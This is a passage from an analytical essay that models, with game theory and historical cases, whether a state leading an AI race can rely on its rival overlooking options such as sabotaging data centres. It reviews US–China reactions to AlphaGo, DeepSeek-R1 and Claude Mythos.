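One player can also be wrong about what the other has thought of. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg 2021) gives an example in which Alice has an action that she believes is secret, but Bob has found out about it. Without that action, the best equilibrium would give each of them a payoff of 3. Alice expects Bob to aim for that equilibrium and uses her secret action, hoping to get 4. Bob anticipates this and protects himself, which leaves Alice with 0 and Bob with 1. If each had known what the other knew, they would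 have got 2 each. A leader would be in Alice's position if a rival's spy had already reported its secret weapon.

Alice has some reason to be confident. Players who understood the whole game would never have used her action, so Bob couldn't have learned about it by studying how others had played. Similarly, a government that studies past crises won't find an option that nobody has used.

A state might also leave an option unused to avoid giving the other side the idea. Feinberg considers a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which both players have thought of defecting, but each believes the other hasn't. A player gets 2 in each round if both cooperate and 3 if it defects alone. The first defection would teach the other player to defect, and both would then get 0 in later rounds. Both players therefore cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, each expecting a total of 21. Two states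 might avoid sabotaging each other's data centres for the same reason. But a state that expected the current race to be decisive would have less reason to hold back, because it would in effect be in the last round.

### When the leader counts on an oversight

Suppose the leader in the race game thinks there is a probability *a* that its rival has thought of sabotage. A rival that hasn't will wait, so racing is worth *5(1 − a)* on average. Holding back is still worth 2, so racing is better only if *a* is below 0.6. A leader that put *a* at 0.5 would therefore race despite expecting a 50% chance of sabotage.

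Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, analyse a similar problem, in which one player has to guess whether its opponent knows about a move that the opponent could make. They point out that a player's move can make the other aware of something. A race could easily do this, because a government that sees its rival tripling its data centres has good reason to ask its advisers what could be done about them.

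Let *r* be the probability that racing alerts a rival that hadn't thought of sabotage. The race succeeds only if the rival is unaware at the start and stays unaware, so it pays only if

*5(1 − a)(1 − r) > 2*

| Chance that racing alerts an unaware rival (*r*) | Racing pays if *a* is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% or more | Never |

If the race is at least 60% likely to alert the rival, the leader should hold back even if it is certain that the rival has never thought of sabotage.

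However, an alerted rival may act too late. Suppose racing always alerts the rival, but a rival that needed the alert starts preparing so late that the leader still gets 3. Racing is then worth *3(1 − a)*, which is more than 2 if *a* is below one third. The rival therefore benefits from having thought of sabotage in advance, even if the race would have given it the idea anyway.

A leader that intends to race has good reason not to alert its rival, but other people may alert it anyway. In another of Feinberg's examples, a coffee-shop owner notices roadworks that could ruin his morning delivery. He doesn't tell his baker, because she could then deliver a day late and still charge the full price. He hasn't considered that one of her employees lives near the roadworks and will message her about them. Academics, journalists and allies can warn a rival state in the same way.

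Papers on MAIM openly discuss sabotaging data centres, and the Global Times has complained about an American report that considered bombing Chinese ones. It would be surprising if nobody in the Chinese government had thought of doing the same to American data centres. A rival is more likely to be completely unaware of responses that nobody has published, but it is hard to give examples of these.

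A leader may also suspect that its rival has a response that the leader hasn't thought of. Halpern and Rêgo represent this response as a "virtual" move, whose consequences the player can only estimate. They suggest that this suspicion might encourage a state to seek peace. In the race game, a 50% chance that an unaware rival has some other effective response would lower the threshold to 20%, just as a 50% chance of alerting the rival does.

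### Doctrine, divided responsibility and disbelief

Many officials may know about an option that never reaches the people who decide. For the leader's purposes, *a* is then the probability that the option reaches the rival's decision-makers in time, which may be much lower than the probability that someone in the rival's government has thought of it.

Military doctrine is one reason a rival can overlook an option. Officers learn which threats to look for and how to respond to them, which saves a lot of time when the enemy behaves as expected. But an air force that plans around airfields, radars and command posts may have no target category for a commercial data centre. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that much of what governments do follows their organisations' existing routines. For example, the Soviet crews who secretly took missiles to Cuba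 in 1962 laid out the sites much as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. Routines can also make a response easier, since a military unit that has practised attacking power grids could use the same methods to cut off a data centre's electricity.

Responsibility is also divided. One agency may know where the leader's most important project is, another may understand why it matters, and a third may have access to the company that maintains its cooling system. Secrecy rules can prevent anyone from putting these facts together. If a proposal for sabotage has to pass through three offices, and each is 80% likely to send it on, it reaches the rival's top officials only 51% of the time. A leader that knew this would race, because 51% is below the 60% threshold.

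Disbelief in the technology is a mistake about payoffs. Officials who doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence, as some influential people in China do, may know how to sabotage a data centre but see no reason to. Disbelief can also leave a government unaware of its options, because few governments ask for a list of responses to a threat they don't believe in. If they change their minds after the race has begun, they have to look for options when they should already be preparing one.

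### Whether stakes, experts and practice correct the errors

People playing for a few dollars may be a poor guide to governments, which have far more at stake, employ experts, and deal with the same rivals for decades. Each of these differences could reduce the errors, and the guessing games provide some evidence on all three.

Camerer and colleagues report one comparison of lower and higher stakes, from a guessing game with an equilibrium of 72. The average guess was 55 when players competed for $1 each per round and 61 when they competed for $4. The estimated number of steps of reasoning roughly doubled, to about five. This supports the reply, but only 14 people played for the higher stakes, and the 90% ranges for the two estimates overlap. A real crisis would also give leaders less time to think, which might cancel some of the benefit.

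The evidence on experts is mixed. These groups all played guessing games with an equilibrium of 0.

| Players | Number of players | Average guess | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
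| Board of Caltech, a science university | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |

People with training in this kind of problem took more steps, but success in running large organisations didn't seem to help. Heads of government are probably more like chief executives and board members than like game theorists, so their experience may not help them either. Still, a lower guess isn't always better. In the first round of Nagel's game, the winning number was about 25, so anyone who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost. Some of the executives may have chosen higher numbers because they sensibly expected their colleagues to stop after a few steps.

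Unlike a chief executive playing a guessing game, a rival also has a staff. If 20 analysts each have an independent 10% chance of thinking of a particular option, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. But analysts with the same training who read the same reports are likely to miss the same things, so the real figure would be lower. The idea then has to reach the people who decide. If it has to pass through the three offices described earlier, the chance that it occurs to an analyst and reaches them is 45%, even starting from the 88% figure.

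Nagel's players moved closer to equilibrium with practice. In one group, the median guess fell from 35 to 3 over four rounds. Guesses fell mainly because the previous round's average kept falling, not because players reasoned further ahead. In most sessions, the most common choice stayed about two steps below that average. This kind of learning requires quick results and several attempts. States get both in everyday espionage and cyber operations, but a rival that failed to prevent a decisive strategic advantage would not get another attempt.

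Practice does less for unawareness, because experience shows only the results of actions that somebody took. Heifetz and colleagues observe that players often discover what they could have done only when they reconsider the moves of an opponent who knew all along. The reply is therefore fairly convincing about depth of reasoning, at least for governments that listen to people trained in it, but much less convincing about missing options, since players in the guessing games start with a complete list of choices.

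### Why an option looks obvious to the analyst

An analyst who has found an option will probably overestimate how likely the rival is to find it too. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that Britain won gave it 57%. An analyst who knows how a past crisis ended may similarly conclude that the losing side ignored an obvious danger.

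People also tend to overestimate how much others know of what they know themselves. For *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber asked people who had seen companies' actual earnings to predict the forecasts of people who hadn't. The informed group's predictions were too close to the actual earnings. Having them trade in a market, where mistakes cost money, reduced the error by about half. In a 1990 experiment at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton had people tap out the rhythm of well-known songs. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the songs, but listeners recognised only 3 out of 120.

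The cognitive hierarchy model seems to imply the opposite, because its players underestimate how hard others have thought. But an analyst can make both mistakes at once. She may assume that the rival has noticed the weakness in her country's data centres, because she can no longer imagine missing it, but that it hasn't foreseen her plan to repair it.

In the race game, either mistake can lower the leader's average payoff by 1.5. If the leader's analysts estimate *a* at 0.9 when it is really 0.3, the leader holds back and gets 2, when racing would have brought 3.5 on average. If they estimate it at 0.3 when it is really 0.9, the leader races and gets 0.5 on average instead of 2. The second mistake also leads to sabotage 90% of the time, and the game leaves out any war that might follow.

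Analysts could get a better estimate by describing the leader's project to officials who are new to the subject, asking what they would do about it, and counting how many suggest sabotage. The description would have to omit attacks on data centres, since even a passing reference could give the officials the idea. Ideally, the people asked would also know how the rival's government works, because an option that occurs to most American officials may not occur to their Chinese counterparts.

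## Historical cases of open evidence and a late or missing response

Governments in wars and arms races have overlooked options, misread evidence and acted too late, errors that economists also measure in experiments.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. They announced this in an American journal, and nobody replied. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, looked through American physics journals in a library in Voronezh and found no new papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

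Flyorov's explanation for the silence was better than the innocent one, which was that American physicists had left nuclear research for other war work. Many were in fact working on radar. The Soviet Union had also suspended its own nuclear research in 1941 because most physicists were doing war work, as The New York Review of Books notes in a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. But the number of papers had begun to fall in 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war.

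His letter may not have made much difference. Soviet spies had been reporting on British and American atomic work since 1941, and in *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit these reports with arousing the Kremlin's interest. Until then, officials had assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. Even so, the Soviet programme that began in late 1942 and early 1943 was small. In a September 1944 letter included in the Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading with the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, for more support.

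Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project top priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. According to the Nuclear Museum, Flyorov was present when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Stalin's full commitment came about 47 months after the first detailed spy reports, and the test came another 48 months later, so interpreting the evidence and deciding to act took about as long as building the bomb.

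An earlier decision would probably not have saved all of the first 47 months. For much of that time the German army occupied a large part of the country, and Kurchatov had very little uranium. In 1945 a Soviet mission that included Flyorov found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany. Kurchatov reportedly thought this saved a year. The Soviet bomb still came sooner than US intelligence expected. An estimate of July 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

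An analyst who noticed a similar silence in AI research today could conclude less from it, because the leading companies already withhold their methods for commercial reasons. A sudden stop in a company's product releases would be more suspicious, since it would cost the company money.

### Ufimtsev and stealth aircraft

The Soviet Union missed a different opportunity in its own technical literature. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, presented a more accurate way to calculate how objects scatter radio waves. Physicists could already estimate the reflection from a large surface by treating each point as part of an endless flat plate, but this works badly near an edge. Ufimtsev calculated a correction for the edges and compared his results with exact theory and experiments. An engineer could then estimate an aircraft's visibility on radar by adding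 up the contributions of its panels and edges.

The US Air Force translated the book in 1971. A few years later Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the aircraft company Lockheed, read the translation and within months turned the method into a computer program that let Lockheed compare shapes before building anything. Its first test aircraft designed this way flew in December 1977, and the F-117 stealth fighter entered service in 1983.

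According to *Pytor Ufimtsev*, a short online biography, the Soviet Union all but ignored Ufimtsev's work. The biography is weak evidence, but two other facts are consistent with its claim. Soviet censors let him publish, which suggests that they saw no military use for his theory, and the Soviet air force never fielded a stealth aircraft.

It is less clear that this was an oversight. The F-117's flat panels made it so unstable that it needed computers to stay in the air, and the Soviet Union was well behind in computing. A Soviet designer who had thought of a stealth aircraft might reasonably have decided that his country couldn't build one. The Americans were slow too, taking 13 years to get from the book's publication to Overholser's program. Overholser had a reason to look for the method, because the Pentagon's research agency had recently asked companies for designs that would be hard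 to see on radar. An intelligence service that collects every foreign paper on AI may similarly get little from them until someone has a particular problem to solve.

### Window and mutual restraint

Window was the British name for strips of aluminium foil that aircraft dropped to confuse enemy radar. Each bundle produced an echo like a bomber's. In memoirs serialised in newspapers in 1950 and available in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Churchill recalled suggesting the idea to the government's air defence experts in 1937. The Germans also had the idea. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that each side held back because it feared the other would copy the strips and use them in return.

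This is close to Feinberg's example in which each player avoids defecting so as not to give the other the idea. By mid-1943 the British had less to lose, because they had radar that was harder to jam and most German bombers were busy in Russia and the Mediterranean. The War Cabinet approved Window on 15 July, and the RAF first used it against Hamburg on the night of 24–25 July. According to the History Learning Site, the echoes at one German radar station suggested 11,000 bombers, when there were actually about 790. The RAF lost 12 of them, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% in earlier raids on the city.

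Germany had known about the danger and was still unprepared. By most accounts, air force chief Hermann Göring had stopped research on the foil strips to keep them secret, which also kept German engineers from working on a defence. Once the strips were no longer secret, Germany adapted fairly quickly. Within weeks, many more of its fighters were hunting bombers by eye, using searchlights and the glow of burning cities. By early 1944 a new radar on a different wavelength was in wide use, and on 30–31 March the RAF lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg. German aircraft also dropped foil over London in January 1944, as the British had feared, but Germany had too few bombers left for it to matter much.

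An outside observer in 1942 might have concluded that neither side had thought of Window. A leader in AI could make the same mistake about a rival that had never sabotaged a data centre. The rival might not have thought of sabotage, or it might be holding back until it had less to fear from retaliation.

### The Ardennes in 1940

France expected Germany to attack through central Belgium, and planned to send its best forces there. The Ardennes, a region of wooded hills further south, seemed a poor route for a large army with tanks. In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat tested this belief in a map exercise. He concluded that the Ardennes were impossible to defend as things stood, and that German forces could reach the river Meuse in 60 hours, three hours more than they took in May 1940. Other officers accused him of pessimism in 1938, and work on the improvements he wanted had hardly begun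 when war broke out.

The French had good reasons for their forecast. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, notes that Germany's first three plans, drafted between October 1939 and January 1940, put the main attack in Belgium. In January, a German aircraft carrying some of these plans came down in Belgium, which gave the Allies further evidence for what they already believed. Germany moved the main attack to the Ardennes in February, which left the French less than three months to detect that their forecast no longer matched the German plan.

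They still received a warning from Pierre Taittinger, a member of parliament, who in March inspected the defences around Sedan, where the Germans would cross the Meuse. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector* quotes his report to the war minister and the army's commander, which called the defences "rudimentary, not to say embryonic". The article describes Taittinger as the only Frenchman who guessed where the main attack would come, but Prételat guessed it too.

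The most damaging French mistake was to overestimate the time they had to respond, because they assumed that the Germans would cross the Meuse in the usual way. French commanders knew that the Germans might come through the Ardennes, but expected them to stop at the river for several days to bring up artillery, which would leave time to reinforce Sedan. The Germans used dive bombers in place of much of the artillery and crossed on 13 May, the fourth day of the campaign. A rival could make a similar mistake if it relied on Pimpale's estimate that a leader would need two to five years to build satellites and interceptors, and the leader found a quicker substitute.

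France also had few reserves to send. The French army's study of training between the wars, *Entraînement armée française pendant l'Entre-deux-guerres* (2019), criticises the plan to advance into Belgium for using up forces that could have met an attack further south. It also stresses how much the Germans risked, since their columns sat in traffic jams on forest roads where Allied bombers could have done great damage. In *Strange Victory* (2000), the historian Ernest May argued that German planners had studied how French commanders made decisions and counted on them to react slowly; the plan would have been much riskier against a quicker opponent.

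### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, after Israeli intelligence had watched both armies build up along the front lines in unprecedented numbers. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* describes an Israeli assessment of 2 October, which cited information that Syria was about to launch a major attack on the Golan Heights but added that Syria was far from believing it could succeed alone. On 1 and 3 October, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, a lieutenant on the Egyptian front gave his superior documents on Egypt's war preparations.

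The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed these failures largely on what Israelis called "the conception". Intelligence officers believed that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They therefore interpreted the Egyptian build-up as an exercise like earlier ones and the Syrian build-up as defensive.

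By then the conception was out of date, because the Israelis misjudged what Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted and what Egypt would gain by attacking. They knew that Egypt could attack but, as Brookings' *The fog of certainty* explains, they assumed that the Arab states would not start a war they couldn't win. Sadat thought that holding some territory for a few days would make the superpowers intervene and force Israel to negotiate.

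Israel's intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, also left some of his best sources switched off. These were secret listening devices that officials called the "special means". His officers repeatedly begged him to activate them, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), but he refused until the morning of the attack. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, were reassured because they thought the devices were already on and had picked up nothing important.

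In May 1973 the Israeli command considered an attack more likely than it did in October, but no attack came. According to a note in Richard Betts's article *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Elazar lost credibility over this and could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In the earlier calculations, a false alarm was only a mistaken estimate, but in practice it can also discredit whoever believed it, so that the next warning carries less weight.

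At about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October, Zeira reported that war would begin at 6 p.m. It began at about 2 p.m., nine and a half hours after his report. The army had relied on his assurance that he could always give enough notice for an orderly call-up of the reserves, and it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without them. Prime Minister Golda Meir ordered full mobilisation that morning but rejected Elazar's proposal to strike first because she feared losing American support. Israel recovered within days and was winning by the ceasefire, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died.

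Some of this account is in dispute. King Hussein of Jordan had met Meir secretly in September, and Brookings' *Enigma* describes a continuing controversy over whether he explicitly warned her of an attack. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune rejects the whole explanation based on the conception. It accuses the commission of bias against the intelligence officers and points to a diplomatic plan, agreed between Meir and Henry Kissinger, that assumed Israel would quickly stop an invasion. If that is right, political leaders deserve more of the blame, but it would not explain why the intelligence branch was still calling war unlikely on 5 October.

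### Wohlstetter and Betts on why warnings fail

The best-known explanation of such failures comes from a study of the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Wohlstetter found that the United States had plenty of relevant intelligence, but that it was scattered among several agencies and mixed with much misleading material. She called the useful evidence "signals" and the rest "noise". According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, some of the intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had made Americans less alert. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win, and Israel made the same mistake about Egypt in 1973.

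Wohlstetter warned that the signals look clear only in retrospect. She observed that there was "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). Flyorov, Prételat and Taittinger seem far-sighted now partly because we know they were right.

Betts puts more of the blame on leaders. *Surprise Attack* argues that intelligence services usually warn political leaders, and that surprise attacks succeed because the leaders don't believe the warnings. His earlier *Analysis, War, and Decision* argues that no reorganisation can prevent such failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates.

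Wohlstetter sees the main difficulty as recognising the signal, whereas Betts sees it as getting leaders to act once somebody has recognised it. Pearl Harbor fits Wohlstetter's account, while France in 1940 fits Betts's better because Prételat and Taittinger both warned the people in charge. Israel in 1973 is harder for Betts's account to explain because the political leaders believed their intelligence service, which told them that war was unlikely.

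Betts is more persuasive in arguing that a reform that corrects one weakness can create another. In 1941 American intelligence was too scattered, so centralising it looked like the answer. But in 1973 a single Israeli body evaluated all the intelligence, and after the Agranat Commission criticised this, Israel gave the foreign ministry and Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, a larger part in analysis. Deciding whom to trust is just as hard. *Analysis, War, and Decision* notes that a US Senate committee partly blamed the failure to foresee the 1974 Cyprus crisis on officials who paid more attention to raw reports than to finished analysis. In October 1973 the Israelis had made the opposite mistake of trusting the analysis over the raw reports.

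Israel's reforms did not prevent another surprise on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) reports that military and intelligence leaders were too confident in their technology, and that intelligence officers were not open to repeated warnings from observers on the border. It argues that these psychological and organisational failures reinforced each other, and that analysts have neglected the role of politics.

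For a government worried about a rival's AI, better intelligence collection and faster analysis would address the problem Wohlstetter described, but they would do little to persuade a president who had already decided that superintelligence was science fiction.

### The Dreadnought and typical response times

Germany's reply to HMS Dreadnought shows how fast a state can respond when it already has most of what it needs. Britain began building the battleship in October 1905 and completed it in December 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns, compared with four on most earlier battleships, and was faster. Naval officers abroad understood it easily. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had publicly proposed a similar ship in 1903, and the United States and Japan were working on their own.

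Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy's building programme, had his designers draw up larger ships. In 1906 he persuaded parliament to pay for them and for widening the Kiel Canal to fit them. Germany began building the first of these battleships, the Nassau, in July 1907, and it entered service in October 1909. Tirpitz already had shipyards, gunmakers and a long-term building plan. He also saved time by keeping piston engines instead of turbines, and the Nassau's guns were smaller than the Dreadnought's.

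Germany's reply prevented Britain from using its new ship to put the German navy out of the naval race. But Britain then built faster, and in 1914 it still had about 20 dreadnoughts to Germany's 13. Admiral John Fisher, who had championed the Dreadnought, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew stronger, but the king refused.

| Advance | A rival's answer | Delay |
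|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought, December 1906 | The Nassau, October 1909 | 34 months |
| Window, July 1943 | New German radar in wide use, early 1944 | About 6 months |
| First American atomic test, July 1945 | First Soviet test, August 1949 | 49 months |
| F-117 stealth fighter, October 1983 | China's J-20 stealth fighter, 2017 | About 34 years |

All four responses were late under the timing condition, because the leader could use its advance before the rival had responded. The rivals still had a chance to catch up because none of these leads was decisive on its own. One battleship could not defeat the German navy, and the United States had only a small stock of atomic bombs in the late 1940s. A rival facing a decisive strategic advantage might not have that chance.

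In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them now takes much more specialised experience, which a country can't get by stealing plans. They compare Imperial Germany, which quickly caught up with the Dreadnought, with China, which struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive espionage.

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations that require a lot of reorganisation, such as aircraft carriers, spread slowly. The theory supports Lonergan's doubt that a state which develops advanced AI will also integrate it well into its armed forces.

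Economists have measured delays more systematically for civilian technology. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average, though newer technologies spread faster. That average is far too long an estimate for China or the United States, because it includes many poor countries and most of the countries had no rival to catch up with. The delays still suggest that adopting a technology is often harder than learning about it.

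### Why famous cases exaggerate failure

Historians write many more books about surprise attacks than about attacks that never came. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, the United States thwarts probable attacks far more often than attacks succeed, but the thwarted ones get less attention.

Suppose governments face 100 serious threats and respond in time to 80 and too late to 20. All 20 failures become famous, but only 8 of the successes do, because the rest seem uneventful. A historian who counts the famous cases might conclude that governments respond too late 71% of the time (20 of 28), when the true figure is 20%.

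A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Avi Shlaim, quoted in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, pointed out that if analysts predict an attack and the attacker calls it off because it has lost surprise, the prediction turns out to be false. Israel's alarm of May 1973 may be an example. If Egypt was planning to attack then and Israel's preparations deterred it, Elazar lost credibility even though his alarm was justified. Historians disagree about how serious Egypt's plans were that spring.

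Conversely, an analyst can build a good record by never warning anyone. The same article repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice. He was right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars.

A similar bias affects who gets remembered. Flyorov is famous because the Americans were in fact building a bomb. Other scientists may have written to their governments about secret weapons that didn't exist, and historians would have little reason to look for their letters. Without knowing how many such false warnings there were, nobody can say how much attention a government should have paid to a letter like his.

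A better estimate of how often governments respond in time would start from a list of threats, regardless of what followed, just as a count of nuclear programmes includes those nobody attacked. It would also have to allow for partial success. Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings fall on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. Israel in 1973 would be somewhere in between, since the final warning came early enough for it to begin mobilising but too late to do so in an orderly way.

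## How the United States and China have reacted to each other's AI advances

The United States and China have been reacting to each other's AI advances for about a decade. Companies made most of these advances and announced them publicly, so delays in responding came mainly from interpreting the news and deciding what to do about it.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, four games to one. About 60 million people in China reportedly watched the first game. In January DeepMind had described its method in the journal *Nature* and revealed that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, but Lee still expected to win easily.

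In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese Go player then ranked first in the world, and Chinese authorities reportedly told the media not to broadcast the match live. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

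China's State Council had already listed AI among its priorities in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". That description has some support, since two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians. The match probably brought money and attention to something officials already wanted to do, though the State Council's AI plan still took another 16 months.

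China did not respond quickly to the next advance, even though it had a national plan. OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, but no Chinese company had a comparable product ready when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

American technology and defence circles noticed the Chinese plan immediately, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces American fears of losing such a race to 2017. The most important American response did not come until October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By then some officials also believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, so the plan was not the only reason for the restrictions.

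### What was public before DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its value by nearly $600 billion, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Many Americans had concluded that a little-known Chinese company could match the best American models for a few million dollars.

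They could have learned most of what mattered earlier, much of it from papers in English.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese press reports that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned more than 10,000 Nvidia chips |
| February 2024 | The reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek later used to train R1 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, which was cheap enough to start a price war in China |
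| 20 November 2024 | A preview of R1, which DeepSeek said rivalled OpenAI's first reasoning model on two mathematics tests |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, with a report that put its final training run at $5.6 million |

Some Americans followed China's AI progress in 2024. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead of China, but by the end of the year he thought China had caught up remarkably fast. In November, ChinaTalk published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

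Outsiders therefore mainly misinterpreted the information they had, since anyone could have downloaded and tested V3 a month before the shares fell. They did lack one piece of information, which was how many chips DeepSeek had. The $5.6 million covered a training run on 2,048 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation. It is also possible that American intelligence agencies understood DeepSeek well but no senior officials read their reports.

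After underestimating DeepSeek, many Americans overestimated it. The V3 report stated that the model's $5.6 million training cost excluded earlier research and experiments, but commentators compared that figure with American companies' entire budgets. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in AI costs. He had an interest in playing down a competitor's achievement, but he was right that the $5.6 million was not comparable to a company's whole budget.

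The US government then struggled to settle on a response. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would grant them. By November 2026 China could buy the more powerful H200.

### Overestimating China

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, argued in a 2026 article for ChinaTalk that many Americans are still reacting to the DeepSeek shock. Tests consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep finding other reasons to think China is about to win. Qian groups these reasons into six beliefs about China's talent, electricity, data, commercial success, open models and speed of adoption. She thinks people who hold them confuse ambitions with achievements, resources with useful capabilities, and single examples with the whole country.

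China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips and memory, which extra power can't replace. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still working at one in 2025, though Americans point to a few prominent researchers who have gone home to China.

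Amodei and others say the United States can slow its AI development only by as much as it leads China. If the lead were seven months and officials acted as though it were two, they would give up five months they could have spent on safety. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

She is convincing about which country has the best models. But we can learn little from her talent figure about researchers who never left China, and DeepSeek relied heavily on them. Adoption also matters more than model quality for military power, since an army with slightly worse AI in many more drones might have the advantage.

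Some people also profit from the alarm. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the Chinese threat to argue for looser regulation and larger military budgets. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the AI war. Transformer acknowledges that some of these people sincerely believe what they say. But a government that hears mostly from interested parties will have a high false-alarm rate, so it should require more warnings before it acts.

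### China's reaction to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company withheld it from the public and shared it for defensive work with selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic doesn't officially offer its models in China, but ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* records that Chinese analysts and technology media were discussing this one within days.

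A representative of a Chinese think tank soon asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and the company immediately refused, according to a New York Times report summarised in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted "Mythos" AI Model*. In June, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, warned in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) that the breakthrough might intensify geopolitical competition.

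By August, officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon, according to unnamed sources in NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*. The officials were not preparing immediate action against Anthropic, but they were considering sanctions on American AI companies, to be used only if the United States first acted against Chinese ones.

In mid-September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The public warning was already out of date, since it came five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and shortly after OpenAI had begun releasing the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Chen's ministry presumably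 knew much of this before he spoke publicly.

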